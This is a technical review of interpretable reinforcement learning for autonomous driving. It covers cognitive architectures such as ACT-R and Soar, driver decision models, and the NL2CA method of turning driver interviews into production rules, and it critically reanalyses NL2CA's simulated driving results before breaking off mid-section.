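# Interpretable reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: cognitive models, reasoning paths and safety validation

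## Background: learned driving policies and models of human driving decisions

Interpretable reinforcement learning for autonomous driving studies driving software that learns by trial and error and whose decisions a person can understand. The software learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what a vehicle perceives to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs actions without reasons for them. One line of work tries to fix this by pairing the learner with a *cognitive model*, a computational model of the steps by which a person perceives, deliberates and decides. Each action then comes with a *reasoning path*, the ordered record of intermediate conclusions and rules that leads from the perceived scene to the action. Peijun Ye's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls this pairing cognitive reinforcement learning. The literature on it is small, and the methods have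 been tested in simulation.

Learned driving policies and models of human driving decisions have different aims. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, is used to train policies that drive well, whatever internal process produces the behaviour. Cognitive modelling comes from psychology and aims to represent the process behind human decisions, including the errors it produces, so a model of a distracted driver should drift out of its lane.

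A right turn can illustrate both learned driving policies and models of human driving decisions. Suppose a car in a country that drives on the right is turning right on a green light at a signalized intersection. Pedestrians crossing the side street usually have a walk signal at the same time, and one steps off the kerb as the car begins to turn. The car should give way. It can slow down early or stop at the edge of the crosswalk. It could also brake at the last moment, but that would be poor driving. A human driver who did any of these could explain that the pedestrian was on the crosswalk and had the right of way, and that there was no room to go first.

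### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, through repeated attempts and a numerical score. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, formulates the problem as a Markov decision process. The *state* is a list of features describing the situation. For the right turn, it could include the colour of the signal, the car's speed and distance from the crosswalk, and the pedestrian's position and pace. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as carrying on, slowing down or stopping. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a *reward* function returns a single number for the step just taken. An engineer might write a reward that adds a little for progress and subtracts a little for hard braking and a great deal for a collision.

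The agent maximizes the *return*, which is the rewards added up over time. A policy, written π, either names one action for each state or gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s. Two *value* functions grade it. V(s) estimates the return from state s onwards if the agent follows the policy, and Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, corrects its estimates after every step:

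$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose, for example, that the current estimate for carrying on through the turn is 2. The car carries on, the pedestrian jumps back, and the reward is −10. If the best action in the next state has an estimate of 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate for carrying on is 2 + 0.1 × (−10 + 0.9 − 2) = 0.89. After enough such updates, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will slow down for people, although no term in the update represents a person or her right of way.

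A table can store the Q values for small problems, but driving has far too many states, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to approximate the values or represent the policy directly.

A common method for training a policy network is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent drives for a while under its current policy and keeps a record. A separately learned value function supplies a baseline for each state, and the *advantage* Â of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than that baseline. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The danger is an update so large that it wrecks the policy. In the form that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, with ρ here for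 the ratio of new to old probability, PPO maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left( \min\left( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \right) \right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and ε sets how far the ratio may usefully move from 1. Suppose the old policy slowed down with probability 0.5, slowing down had a positive advantage, and ε is 0.2. The objective pays for raising that probability to 0.6 and pays nothing beyond. Taking the minimum of the two terms makes the objective a pessimistic bound: the clip can cancel the gain from a large change, never the loss.

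Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, list reinforcement learning among the techniques that developers use widely in simulation and, increasingly, in vehicles on real roads. In simulation, a learned single-vehicle policy can control the automated car, or engineers can copy it to control the surrounding vehicles. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Decision-Making and Control*, cover uses in tactical decisions, motion control and end-to-end driving, where one network maps sensor input to the controls. They also say that the methods still need to learn more efficiently and generalize better across conditions.

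### An action and no reason

In the right-turn scene, a trained network might output probabilities of 0.02 for carrying on, 0.91 for slowing down and 0.07 for stopping. Anyone who has the file can inspect every weight behind these figures, but training adjusted the weights to raise the return, without tying any of them to a concept such as right of way. The value estimate helps little, because if it falls from 8 to 3 as the pedestrian steps out, an engineer learns only that the expected return has dropped, not why.

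This matters because the same action can have different causes. One network may slow down for a moving pedestrian, and another for the walk signal, which nearly always accompanied a moving pedestrian in training. The two behave alike until somebody crosses against the signal. Test drives expose the difference only if they include that case, and a tester who could see what each network was responding to would know to include it.

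Saulières distinguishes two remedies for opaque policies. Researchers can make the policy itself readable (an *intrinsic* approach), for example by learning IF-THEN rules or a decision tree, so that they can explain an action by pointing to the rule or branch that produced it. Or they can leave the policy opaque and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which comes from something other than the process that made the decision. Under interpretable policies, Saulières lists 54 papers that learn a readable policy directly, 12 of them as rules, and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy.

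Those surrogates come from *distillation*, which means training a simple, readable policy to copy a complex one. A surrogate explains the car's behaviour in the strict sense only if it drives the car. If the original network still drives, a surrogate such as a decision tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it can be wrong wherever it copies the network imperfectly. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reasoning path is what produced the action.

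### Copying behaviour and modelling thought

Learning from human drivers does not by itself reveal the reasons for driving decisions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, starts from recorded pairs of state and human action. In Rahmani and colleagues' formulation, training minimizes the average mismatch between the network's action and the recorded one. A network that does this well will slow for a pedestrian much as people do, which makes it a good model of behaviour. A cognitive model must also specify what the driver looked at, remembered and compared before acting, and in what order.

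In *Human-inspired autonomous driving*, Plebe, Svensson and colleagues (2024) classify the field by what researchers borrow from people. At the behavioural level, researchers draw on observations of people driving. At the functional level, they draw on mental abilities such as attention, memory and decision making. Two further levels cover the large-scale organization of the brain and single neurons. Only three of the papers in the collection mainly use a computational cognitive architecture, so most of it is not cognitive modelling in the sense relevant to this report. Plebe and colleagues found no systematic principle behind what researchers choose to borrow, and they call the choice opportunistic.

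They also defend using human drivers as models for a machine, even though people crash cars. They argue that the major human causes of crashes are impairments such as alcohol, tiredness, distraction and recklessness, and that a machine could copy the skill without these. This is reasonable for driving skill, but it fits less well with the cognitive architectures, which deliberately include human limits such as slow foot movements and fading memory.

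### ACT-R and Soar

A *cognitive architecture* is a general framework for building cognitive models. It specifies the memory systems, timing and decision mechanism, and the modeller adds the knowledge for a particular task. The two oldest and most widely used are ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) and Soar. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, traces many of their differences to their purposes. Researchers built ACT-R chiefly to model human behaviour and Soar chiefly to build capable AI agents, though they have used each for both purposes. Both run a loop of perceiving, matching, selecting and acting.

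ACT-R has two stores of knowledge. Declarative memory holds *chunks*, small units such as "there is a car to my left", each with an activation level that decays with time and rises with use. Procedural memory holds *production rules*, IF-THEN rules that fire when their conditions match the current situation. Small buffers between these stores and the outside world hold the current goal, the item in view, the memory just retrieved and the movement under way.

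1. Perceive: the visual module places a description of the attended object in its buffer, say "person, on crosswalk, moving".
2. Match: ACT-R compares the IF side of the production rules with the contents of the buffers.
3. Select: if several rules match, they compete, and one wins.
4. Act: the THEN side of the winner changes a buffer, requests a memory or a glance, or starts a movement.

Competition is where *utility* comes in, the learned number that decides how likely a rule is to fire when several match. Imagine two rules for the right turn. The first reads: IF the goal is to turn right and a person is on the crosswalk, THEN make yielding the goal. The second reads: IF the goal is to turn right and the person is still far from the car's path, THEN go on turning. At the moment the pedestrian leaves the kerb, both match. As *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) puts the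 division of labour, utility separates logical applicability from expected desirability. The conditions settle which rules make sense and the number settles which of the sensible ones is worth following. (Learning these numbers from driving data is the step that turns an ACT-R-style rule set into cognitive reinforcement learning.)

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a system in which *operators*, candidate actions or mental steps, compete for selection, and rules containing small pieces of knowledge about operators fire in parallel. After perceptual input arrives in working memory, elaboration rules add conclusions drawn from it, such as "pedestrian in path". Proposal rules suggest operators that suit the situation, such as *continue* and *yield*, and evaluation rules attach *preferences* to them. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark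 one as best or worst, reject one, or give a number. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select an operator, and application rules carry it out, for instance by writing a brake command to the motor buffer. Conclusions last only as long as their conditions hold. If the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb, "pedestrian in path" disappears from working memory, along with any rejection of *continue* that depended on it.

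Sometimes the preferences do not determine which operator to select, for example when the pedestrian has stopped halfway to look at a phone and no evaluation rule covers that. Soar then reaches an *impasse*. There are three kinds: no operator is proposed, several are proposed and the preferences do not decide between them, or the selected operator stays in place because the rules for carrying it out are missing or the action takes time. Soar responds by opening a substate, a separate workspace in which it can reason about the problem with the same machinery, for example by simulating the result of each operator in turn. The substate closes once its result makes a decision possible.

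*Chunking*, which is unrelated to ACT-R's chunks, then turns the episode into a rule. Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result and collects the facts it depended on from outside the substate. Those facts become the IF side of a new rule, and the result becomes its THEN side. The next time Soar encounters a pedestrian with a phone, the rule fires at once, with no impasse. Soar does not chunk a result that depends on choices made by numeric preference, because the reasoning in the substate has to be deterministic for the rule to hold.

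Soar also includes reinforcement learning, which is the closest counterpart in either architecture to the hybrid driving systems. A numeric preference can hold a Q value, the expected return of an operator in the situations that match the rule, and Soar updates this value after the operator has run. Soar uses these values only when the other preferences leave more than one operator to choose from. A developer can therefore write a rule that always rejects driving at a pedestrian and use learning to choose among the remaining operators. Laird argues from the design that this arrangement can speed up learning and lower the risk of dangerous behaviour, but the argument holds only if the hand-written rules cover the dangers.

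These architectures mostly do supply reasons for their decisions. Each run leaves a trace of what matched, what competed and what fired, and this trace is the decision process itself, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. However, the trace doesn't explain the numeric utilities. If the yielding rule beats the turning rule because its utility is 7 and the other's is 4, the trace gives the rules' conditions and the outcome, but the 7 and the 4 summarize past rewards in the same way that a Q value does. Soar's symbolic preferences preserve more of the reason ("reject *continue*, pedestrian in path") than its numeric ones. A rule learned through chunking fires without the deliberation that once justified it, so finding the full justification requires going back to the episode in which Soar formed the rule.

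Soar's distinction between rules that fire at once and slower work in a substate corresponds only loosely to dual-process theory, which divides human thought into fast, automatic processes (System 1) and slow, deliberate ones (System 2). In driving, System 1 would take an experienced driver's foot off the accelerator when someone steps out, while System 2 would work out what the person with the phone is likely to do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a secondary source on this point, reports that the literature on Soar considers two ways of mapping the systems onto the architecture, rejects one as overly simplistic, and concludes that the categories are hard to assign to specific processes without further analysis. Dual-process theory is also only a classification. It gives no reasons for a particular turn and predicts no choice or response time until someone builds a model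 that specifies how the two systems work.

### Salvucci's driver

Salvucci's *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (2006) describes the best-known driver model built in a cognitive architecture, an ACT-R model of driving on a multilane highway with moderate traffic. Its three components, for control, monitoring and decision making, take turns in a single tight loop because ACT-R's central processor does one thing at a time.

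Control handles steering and speed. The model attends to two points on the road. The near point lies 10 m ahead in the centre of the lane and gives the car's present position. The far point is the vanishing point of a straight road, the tangent point of a bend, or the car in front, and it indicates where the road goes next. Each pass through the loop changes the steering angle φ by

$$\Delta\varphi = k_{\mathrm{far}}\,\Delta\theta_{\mathrm{far}} + k_{\mathrm{near}}\,\Delta\theta_{\mathrm{near}} + k_I\,\theta_{\mathrm{near}}\,\Delta t$$

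where the θs are the visual angles to the two points and the constants are 16, 4 and 3. The first two terms hold the points steady and the third pulls the car toward the lane centre. To change lanes, the model simply starts to use the points of the other lane. A similar equation adjusts acceleration to keep a gap of about one second to the car ahead. One rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire and a control update takes three rules, so the model corrects its course at most once every 150 milliseconds and drives imperfectly, much as people do.

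The model monitors its surroundings only when the car is steady in its lane. On each pass, it has a 0.20 probability of glancing at one of four areas (the left or right lane, either ahead or in the mirror). It stores any vehicle it finds there as a memory chunk, which fades over time. Salvucci notes that a model relying on memory instead of a fresh glance could forget a car in the blind spot, but he says this prediction is untested.

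Decision making covers lane changes, the part of the model that comes closest to giving reasons as a driver would. If the car is in the right lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 2.0 seconds, a rule proposes a change to the left. The model first tries to recall a vehicle in the left lane, then looks ahead and in the mirror. If it recalls or sees one within 40 m, the *decide-no* rule fires and the car stays in its lane. Otherwise *decide-yes* fires. The trace of these steps explains the decision in terms a passenger could follow: the car ahead is slow and the left lane is clear both in memory and by sight, so the model overtakes. The steering that follows has no such explanation beyond its equation, and perhaps human steering has none either.

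Salvucci compared the model's driving with that of human participants in the same simulated environment. The model accounts for their steering profiles, lane positions and distribution of gaze in lane keeping, curves and lane changes. The gaze data are valuable because where people look is evidence about the steps leading to an action, not only about the action itself. The parameters call for some caution, however. Salvucci estimated four of the twelve to fit the human data, and all four belong to steering. He set the other eight informally, including the 2.0 seconds and the 40 m that the model's readable reasons depend on. The human data are therefore stronger evidence about the steering equations than about the readable reasons.

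The model also has no rules for pedestrians or intersections. A modeller could write some, and the architecture would add its own constraints. In Salvucci's model, for example, moving the foot from accelerator to brake takes 200 milliseconds to prepare and 500 to execute, during which a car turning at 20 km/h travels almost 4 m. But somebody would still have to write and tune rules by hand for every new situation. *CogDriver*, a later ACT-R model that completes long drives in a virtual environment, includes both errors and learning. However, it models human driving only in simulation and provides no evidence that such a model could control a real car.

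### Evidence accumulation

Another tradition in psychology models the same decisions with hardly any structure at all. In an *evidence-accumulation model*, noisy evidence for one option over another builds up until it reaches a boundary, and at that moment the person responds. The standard version is the drift-diffusion model, which Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, write as

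$$dD = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW(t)$$

D is the evidence so far, v is the drift (the average rate at which evidence comes in), and σ dW is random noise. The process starts at z and ends when D reaches one of two boundaries, a or −a, which represent choices such as "go" and "wait". Widening the gap between the boundaries makes responses slower but more accurate. A starting point nearer to "go" represents a prior leaning towards that choice. The model adds the time for seeing and for moving the foot separately, as non-decision time.

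Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, applied the idea to gap acceptance, the decision whether to turn across oncoming traffic. Sixteen drivers in a simulator made left turns at intersections where an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arrival. They turned before the car in 47% of 1,878 turns, and did so more often when it was farther away or would take longer to arrive. When drivers went first, their response time increased with the car's time to arrival, but there was no evidence that it depended on distance.

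A plain drift-diffusion model has trouble with this, because the evidence changes while the driver is still making up her mind. So Zgonnikov and colleagues let the drift follow the scene:

$$dx = \alpha\left(TTA + \beta d - \theta_{\mathrm{crit}}\right)dt + dW$$

TTA is the current time to arrival and d the current distance, and evidence favours going whenever their weighted sum exceeds the critical value. The boundaries also move closer together as the other car approaches, so a driver with little time left needs less evidence to decide. With eight free parameters, the model reproduced the response times of all sixteen drivers and fitted the choices of most of them, though it fitted one driver's behaviour less well. It also predicted behaviour in conditions that the researchers had held out of the fitting.

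Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on road users and concluded that evidence-accumulation models often describe response timing better than models with fixed delays or thresholds, but do not consistently outperform other kinds of models. Decision boundaries that close over time improved the models in some studies but not in others, including a later study of left turns. Most of the studies that estimated parameters pooled data across participants, and most did not test the model on new data. The reviewers disclose that 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review.

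Several of the studies concern the other road user in the right-turn scene. Pekkanen and colleagues (2022) modelled when a pedestrian starts to cross in front of a yielding vehicle. Their model accumulates evidence from the vehicle's time to arrival, the rate of change of that time, and the vehicle's distance, and a signal from a display on the outside of the vehicle adds a fixed amount. Tian and colleagues (2025) later reused an accumulation model of this kind without refitting it and found that a simpler model with a perceptual threshold matched the data in more conditions.

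A model of the driver's decision in the right turn would look much like the left-turn model, with the pedestrian's time to reach the car's path replacing the oncoming car's time to arrival. It would predict how often drivers go first and how long they hesitate, and its fitted weights would show which cues a given driver relies on. (Zgonnikov and colleagues could identify two participants who seemed to judge mostly by distance.) It would also describe how the evidence influences the decision from moment to moment more exactly than ACT-R's utilities do. But the model combines all the evidence into one quantity that moves toward a boundary, so a driver who waits because the pedestrian has the right of way could have the same drift, boundary and response time as one who waits because she is afraid of scratching the car.

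## Cognitive reinforcement learning: learning which rules to follow

Salvucci wrote the rules of his driver model by hand. Cognitive reinforcement learning keeps readable rules of that kind but learns from data how strongly to prefer one over another. Rahmani and colleagues give the usual motive for such hybrids, which is that they avoid hand-crafting production rules for complex continuous control while keeping an interpretability that pure reinforcement learning lacks. Over four papers, Ye's group has changed both where the rules come from and what the cognitive model is used for.

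### From grading the driver to being the driver

Qi, Hou and colleagues (2023) proposed the framework in *Cognitive Reinforcement Learning For Autonomous Driving*. Their cognitive model translates the state into "cognitive signals" and uses them to simulate a human decision. The outcome of that decision provides the reward for a reinforcement learner, replacing the engineer's reward function. For example, if the model concluded that a person would yield to a pedestrian, the learner could earn a reward for yielding, and a developer could look up how the model reached that conclusion.

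Qi and colleagues tested the framework in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They report that it performed as well as conventional reinforcement learning and added interpretability. This is a decent result for a method meant to be interpretable, since it suggests that interpretability did not reduce performance. But the interpretable part is the source of the reward. If the learner is a neural network, it still outputs an action without a reason, and the deliberation behind the reward explains only what behaviour training encouraged.

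In 2024, Qi, Hou and Ye presented cognitive reinforcement learning in the *IEEE Journal of Radio Frequency Identification* as an interpretable way for a virtual driver to make decisions. The same year, Li and colleagues presented an interpretable driving model based on this approach at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) later used that model as the baseline in the group's most detailed experiment, reported in *NL2CA*. They describe the model as manually designed and credit its strengths to the experts' prior knowledge.

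NL2CA builds a driving agent from interviews in which drivers explain why they drove as they did. It uses large language models to help turn these explanations into production rules, then trains the rules' utilities on the same drivers' recorded driving. The cognitive model is itself the learner in NL2CA, since its rules determine the action and the reward changes their utilities, whereas in the 2023 framework it produced the reward for a separate learner. The two arrangements share a name, but only NL2CA uses readable rules to get from the scene to an action such as braking.

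### How the utilities change

Return to the right turn, with a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Two production rules match the scene, one that yields and one that proceeds. NL2CA picks between them at random, with odds that depend on their utilities. The formula is a *softmax*, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\sigma}}$$

Here u_i is the utility of rule i, and the sum runs over all matching rules. When the constant σ is very large, the rules fire almost equally often, and when it is very small, the rule with the highest utility fires nearly every time. Deng and colleagues set σ to √2. If only *yield* and *proceed* match, with utilities of 6 and 4, then *yield* fires with probability e^(6/√2) / (e^(6/√2) + e^(4/√2)), which is 0.80.

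After the choice comes a reward R. It is 10 if the model's action agrees with what the human driver did and 0 if it does not. A delay between the firing of the rule and the reward reduces the reward slightly:

$$r_i = R - \beta\,\Delta t$$

Δt is the elapsed time and β is 0.01. If the reward arrives two time steps after *yield* fired, it is worth 10 − 0.02 = 9.98. The utility of the rule then moves part of the way towards this figure:

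$$u_i(n) = u_i(n-1) + \alpha\left(r_i(n) - u_i(n-1)\right)$$

The learning rate α sets how far the utility moves toward the reward. This example uses 0.2, the default in ACT-R according to *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), which presents an ACT-R model of people cooperating with an AI partner in a game. The new utility of *yield* is 6 + 0.2 × (9.98 − 6) = 6.80, and the probability of choosing it over *proceed* rises from 0.80 to 0.88. If the human driver had gone ahead of the pedestrian instead, the reward would have been 0 − 0.02, the utility would have dropped to 4.80, and the probability would have fallen to 0.64.

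All of this comes from ACT-R with small changes. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024), a primer on testing such models against data, gives the same kind of update, with a reward that shrinks over time. It also describes how ACT-R adds noise to the utilities, so that the rule with the higher utility is not always chosen. The time deduction matters because several rules may fire before anything good or bad happens. Laird explains that in ACT-R, one reward updates every rule that has fired since the last reward, so a rule for checking the crosswalk gets credit along with the rule for braking. The rule that fired closest to the reward gets the most credit.

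In *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014), the deduction is the elapsed time, so a reward of 10 that arrives two seconds late is worth 8. NL2CA deducts much less, and a rule that fired a hundred time steps earlier would lose only a tenth of the full reward.

Laird classifies utility learning in both architectures as a form of temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning, but the NL2CA update has no term for the value of the next state. A Q value for *proceed* would take account of where the car ends up afterwards, whereas a utility in NL2CA is closer to a running average of how often people did what the rule recommends, multiplied by ten. The "reward" does not directly measure good driving, and it does not distinguish a human choice that brought the car to its destination from one that ended in a crash.

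Every rule starts with a utility of 0, and the penalty for disagreeing with the human is also 0, so when a new rule gets it wrong, its utility barely changes. The 0, which Deng and colleagues call a negative reward, lowers a rule's utility only if that utility is already above 0. At the illustrative learning rate, a single agreement raises a new rule's utility to about 2, enough for it to fire 80% of the time against a rival still at 0.

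The 2014 ACT-R paper notes that a rule's utility gradually adapts to the average reward the rule receives. Suppose two rules match a situation in which 60% of human drivers yield and 40% proceed. With a small learning rate, the utilities would drift towards 6 and 4, and the model would then yield about 80% of the time, exaggerating the majority's preference. If people split 80 to 20, the utilities would approach 8 and 2, and the model would yield almost 99% of the time. This may be good for driving if the majority is usually right, because it filters out some individual mistakes, but it is bad for a model that should reproduce the variety in human decisions. Rules with more specific conditions can reduce the problem by splitting a mixed situation into several in which nearly everyone agrees.

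The model also always leaves some chance of choosing a bad option. Utilities run from about 0 to about 10, and with σ at √2, a matching rule with utility 0 is still chosen over one with utility 10 about once in 1,200 choices. A Soar developer can reject an operator outright regardless of the learned values, as the pedestrian example showed. With these three equations alone, the only way to rule out driving at somebody is to ensure that no rule recommending it can match.

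### From an interview to a rule

Learned utilities remove some of the hand-tuning, but people still have to supply the rules. Deng and colleagues aim to automate that step too, using a five-stage procedure.

1. Drivers complete a simulated drive, and an interviewer asks them what they decided and why.
2. A small language model translates each segment of the transcript into a formula of *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
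3. A *critic tree* of larger language models looks for faults in the formula and revises it.
4. Another language model converts the formula into production rules, using variables that the driving model can read.
5. Training adjusts the utilities of the rules, as above.

The formulas of LTL describe a whole run of events, one moment after another. Deng and colleagues give the grammar as

$$\varphi ::= \mathrm{true} \mid a \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \neg\varphi \mid \bigcirc\varphi \mid \varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2$$

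The letter a stands for a basic statement such as "a person is on the crosswalk", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". ○φ means that φ holds at the next moment. φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₁ keeps holding until φ₂ becomes true. These operators can be used to define F φ ("finally"), which means that φ holds at some point, and G φ ("globally"), which means that φ holds throughout.

A driver in the right-turn scene might tell the interviewer, "If there's someone on the crosswalk, I slow down." As a formula, this is G(person on crosswalk → slow down), which converts directly into the rule IF a person is on the crosswalk THEN slow down. NL2CA handles speed and steering separately and tries to derive one rule for each. The driver doesn't mention steering, so the language model should answer "pass" for steering.

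Only formulas of the form G(one set of conditions → another) become rules. A statement such as "I waited until she'd got across" needs the *until* operator, and Deng and colleagues discard such formulas because production rules have no equivalent. The loss is smaller than it looks because a driving model repeatedly matches its rules against the scene, so the rule IF a person is on the crosswalk THEN wait will hold the car for as long as she is there. But a set of independent IF-THEN rules cannot represent a sequence such as "I checked the mirror, then the crosswalk, then I went" unless the model also keeps a record of what it has done.

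The conversion also changes the meaning of the formulas it keeps. In logic, G(person on crosswalk → slow down) is a claim about every moment of the drive, so one counterexample makes it false, but as a production rule it is only one candidate among several. Suppose one interviewee says she always slows for someone on the crosswalk and another says he always keeps going if he got there first. In LTL, their formulas would contradict each other whenever a person was on the crosswalk and the car had got there first. As production rules, both can be kept, and their utilities determine how often each is chosen. This is probably what a model of many different drivers needs. But "always" in the formula has become "usually" or "sometimes" in the car's behavior, and a reader can't tell which without seeing the rule's utility.

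Deng and colleagues tested the translation method on two public collections of sentences paired with formulas, a small, difficult one and a large, synthetic one. They first trained the translator, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on examples from the large collection. The critic tree used DeepSeek models, with two critics and a maximum depth of two. On the difficult collection, the method beat both translators that relied only on extra training and language models that translated text directly into formulas. On the large collection, it remained competitive. Having the language model criticize and revise its own work without a tree did not help.

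Methods in which a person guides the translation did very well on the difficult collection but worse on the large one. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of domain. Other researchers have also had trouble moving translators between domains. *ADARULE* (2026) attributes the difficulty to differences in how people phrase things, and to training data that pair sentences with formulas without marking which words matter. Neither collection consists of driving interviews, where people hesitate, backtrack and leave out what seems obvious to them. Good results on the collections are therefore indirect evidence about the translation step that the driving model depends on.

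Deng and colleagues sorted the rules from the interviews into four groups. Some had a format that the inference engine couldn't parse, some duplicated an existing rule, and some contained undefined variables or operators. The rest, which were the majority, counted as viable. But a rule can pass these checks and still misrepresent the driver. For example, "IF a person is on the crosswalk THEN speed up" has a valid format and valid variables. The method is fully automatic by design, so no stage requires drivers to confirm that the rules match what they meant.

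Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) leave that job to people. Their tool for turning written requirements into temporal logic shows users example sequences of events, and each one they accept or reject eliminates some candidate formulas. On five collections of real safety-critical requirements, the tool translated 1.57 times as accurately as the best existing methods and cut manual checking by a factor of up to 10.83. A driver could plausibly answer similar questions about a right turn ("Should the rule allow the car to go while a person is on the crosswalk?") in a few minutes, which seems better than full automation given how much depends on the rules.

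### The driving experiment

Deng and colleagues built three scenes in CARLA. In the first, vehicles occupy every lane ahead on a three-lane highway, and a car on the right cuts into the driver's lane. In the second, the driver turns right at a signalized intersection while a pedestrian tries to cross. In the third, the driver follows a slow car in the left lane of a highway, and when the driver tries to overtake, another car moves over from the far right lane.

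Thirty-four people drove in virtual reality, with about 70 trials in each scene. They were told to reach the destination, obey the traffic rules and avoid collisions. The researchers recorded the controls and surroundings for training, then held the interviews. The rule-based models received precise annotations, such as the pedestrian's position, instead of camera images, so unlike the drivers they did not have to detect her. They then produced steering, throttle and brake commands.

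Deng and colleagues compared three models. The *hand-written* model is the baseline from Li and colleagues. The *literal* model uses rules that stay close to the drivers' words. For the *supplemented* model, a language model also guessed at circumstances the drivers had left out and added them to the rules. All three were trained on the human data, and the reported results are averages over 50 test runs.

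| Scene | Driver | Success (%) | Matching count | 95% interval (%) | Reasoning success (%) | Completion (%) | Time (s) | Lane deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Humans | 53.73 | 36/67 | 42–65 | – | 83.98 | 27.79 | 27.86 |
| | Hand-written | 25.00 | 12/48 | 15–39 | 98.67 | 89.06 | 26.29 | 25.78 |
| | Literal | 58.70 | 27/46 | 44–72 | 87.62 | 82.02 | 26.41 | 9.43 |
| | Supplemented | 12.00 | 6/50 | 6–24 | 93.07 | 77.58 | 22.29 | 10.70 |
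| Intersection | Humans | 84.13 | 53/63 | 73–91 | – | 99.56 | 16.08 | 31.93 |
| | Hand-written | 75.00 | 36/48 | 61–85 | 100.00 | 92.41 | 10.19 | 22.99 |
| | Literal | 85.71 | 42/49 | 73–93 | 99.46 | 99.84 | 7.25 | 20.15 |
| | Supplemented | 76.60 | 36/47 | 63–86 | 99.62 | 99.77 | 8.83 | 22.26 |
| Lane change | Humans | 85.92 | 61/71 | 76–92 | – | 97.59 | 28.71 | 39.88 |
| | Hand-written | 95.92 | 47/49 | 86–99 | 99.73 | 97.81 | 22.42 | 25.54 |
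| | Literal | 91.30 | 42/46 | 80–97 | 100.00 | 89.73 | 30.87 | 35.05 |
| | Supplemented | 63.82 | 30/47 | 50–76 | 100.00 | 89.70 | 19.19 | 21.65 |

The counts and intervals were calculated from Deng and colleagues' percentages and do not appear in their paper. A success rate of 58.70% cannot come from 50 runs, which can only give multiples of 2%, but it fits 27 successes in 46. Most of the other rates for the models also fit between 46 and 49 runs, so some runs seem to be missing from the count. Where several fractions match, the table shows the one with the most runs, up to 50. The 63.82% matches 30 out of 47 if it was rounded down. The human rates fit 67, 63 and 71 trials, in line with "about 70".

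Leaving out the missing runs would be harmless if the simulator had crashed, but they were arguably failures if the model had failed to reach a decision. Counting the literal model's four missing highway runs as failures would lower its score from 58.70% to 54%, and the same correction in the lane-change scene would lower 91.30% to 84%. Neither change would alter the order of the models within a scene.

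The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard approximation for proportions, and they are probably too narrow. With 34 drivers and about 70 trials, most people must have driven each scene about twice, and two drives by the same person are more alike than drives by two different people. For the models, the intervals cover only the variation between runs of one set of rules. If Deng and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, the language models might write different rules from the same interviews, and the table doesn't show how much the results would change.

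Even so, the literal model clearly beat the supplemented one on the highway and in the lane-change scene. Asking a language model to fill in what the drivers left unsaid made the rules worse. At the intersection, the four success rates are too close to rank. In the lane-change scene, the hand-written model scored highest, but its interval overlaps those of the literal model and the humans.

Deng and colleagues emphasize that the literal model had the highest average success rate, 78.57% against 65.30% for the hand-written model. Most of that gap comes from the highway; over the other two scenes, the averages are 88.5% and 85.5%. These results suggest that rules generated automatically from interviews can perform about as well as rules written by experts in three simulated scenes, and that the experts' rules failed badly on the highway. Rahmani and colleagues expect cognitive architectures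 to generalize to new situations without training data, because their behaviour comes from mechanisms rather than pattern matching. This experiment doesn't test that idea, since the interviews, training and test runs all involved the same three scenes.

### Why the highway model reasoned well and drove badly

On the highway, the hand-written model had a reasoning success rate of 98.67% and a driving success rate of 25%. These figures are compatible only if "reasoning success" means something narrower than it sounds.

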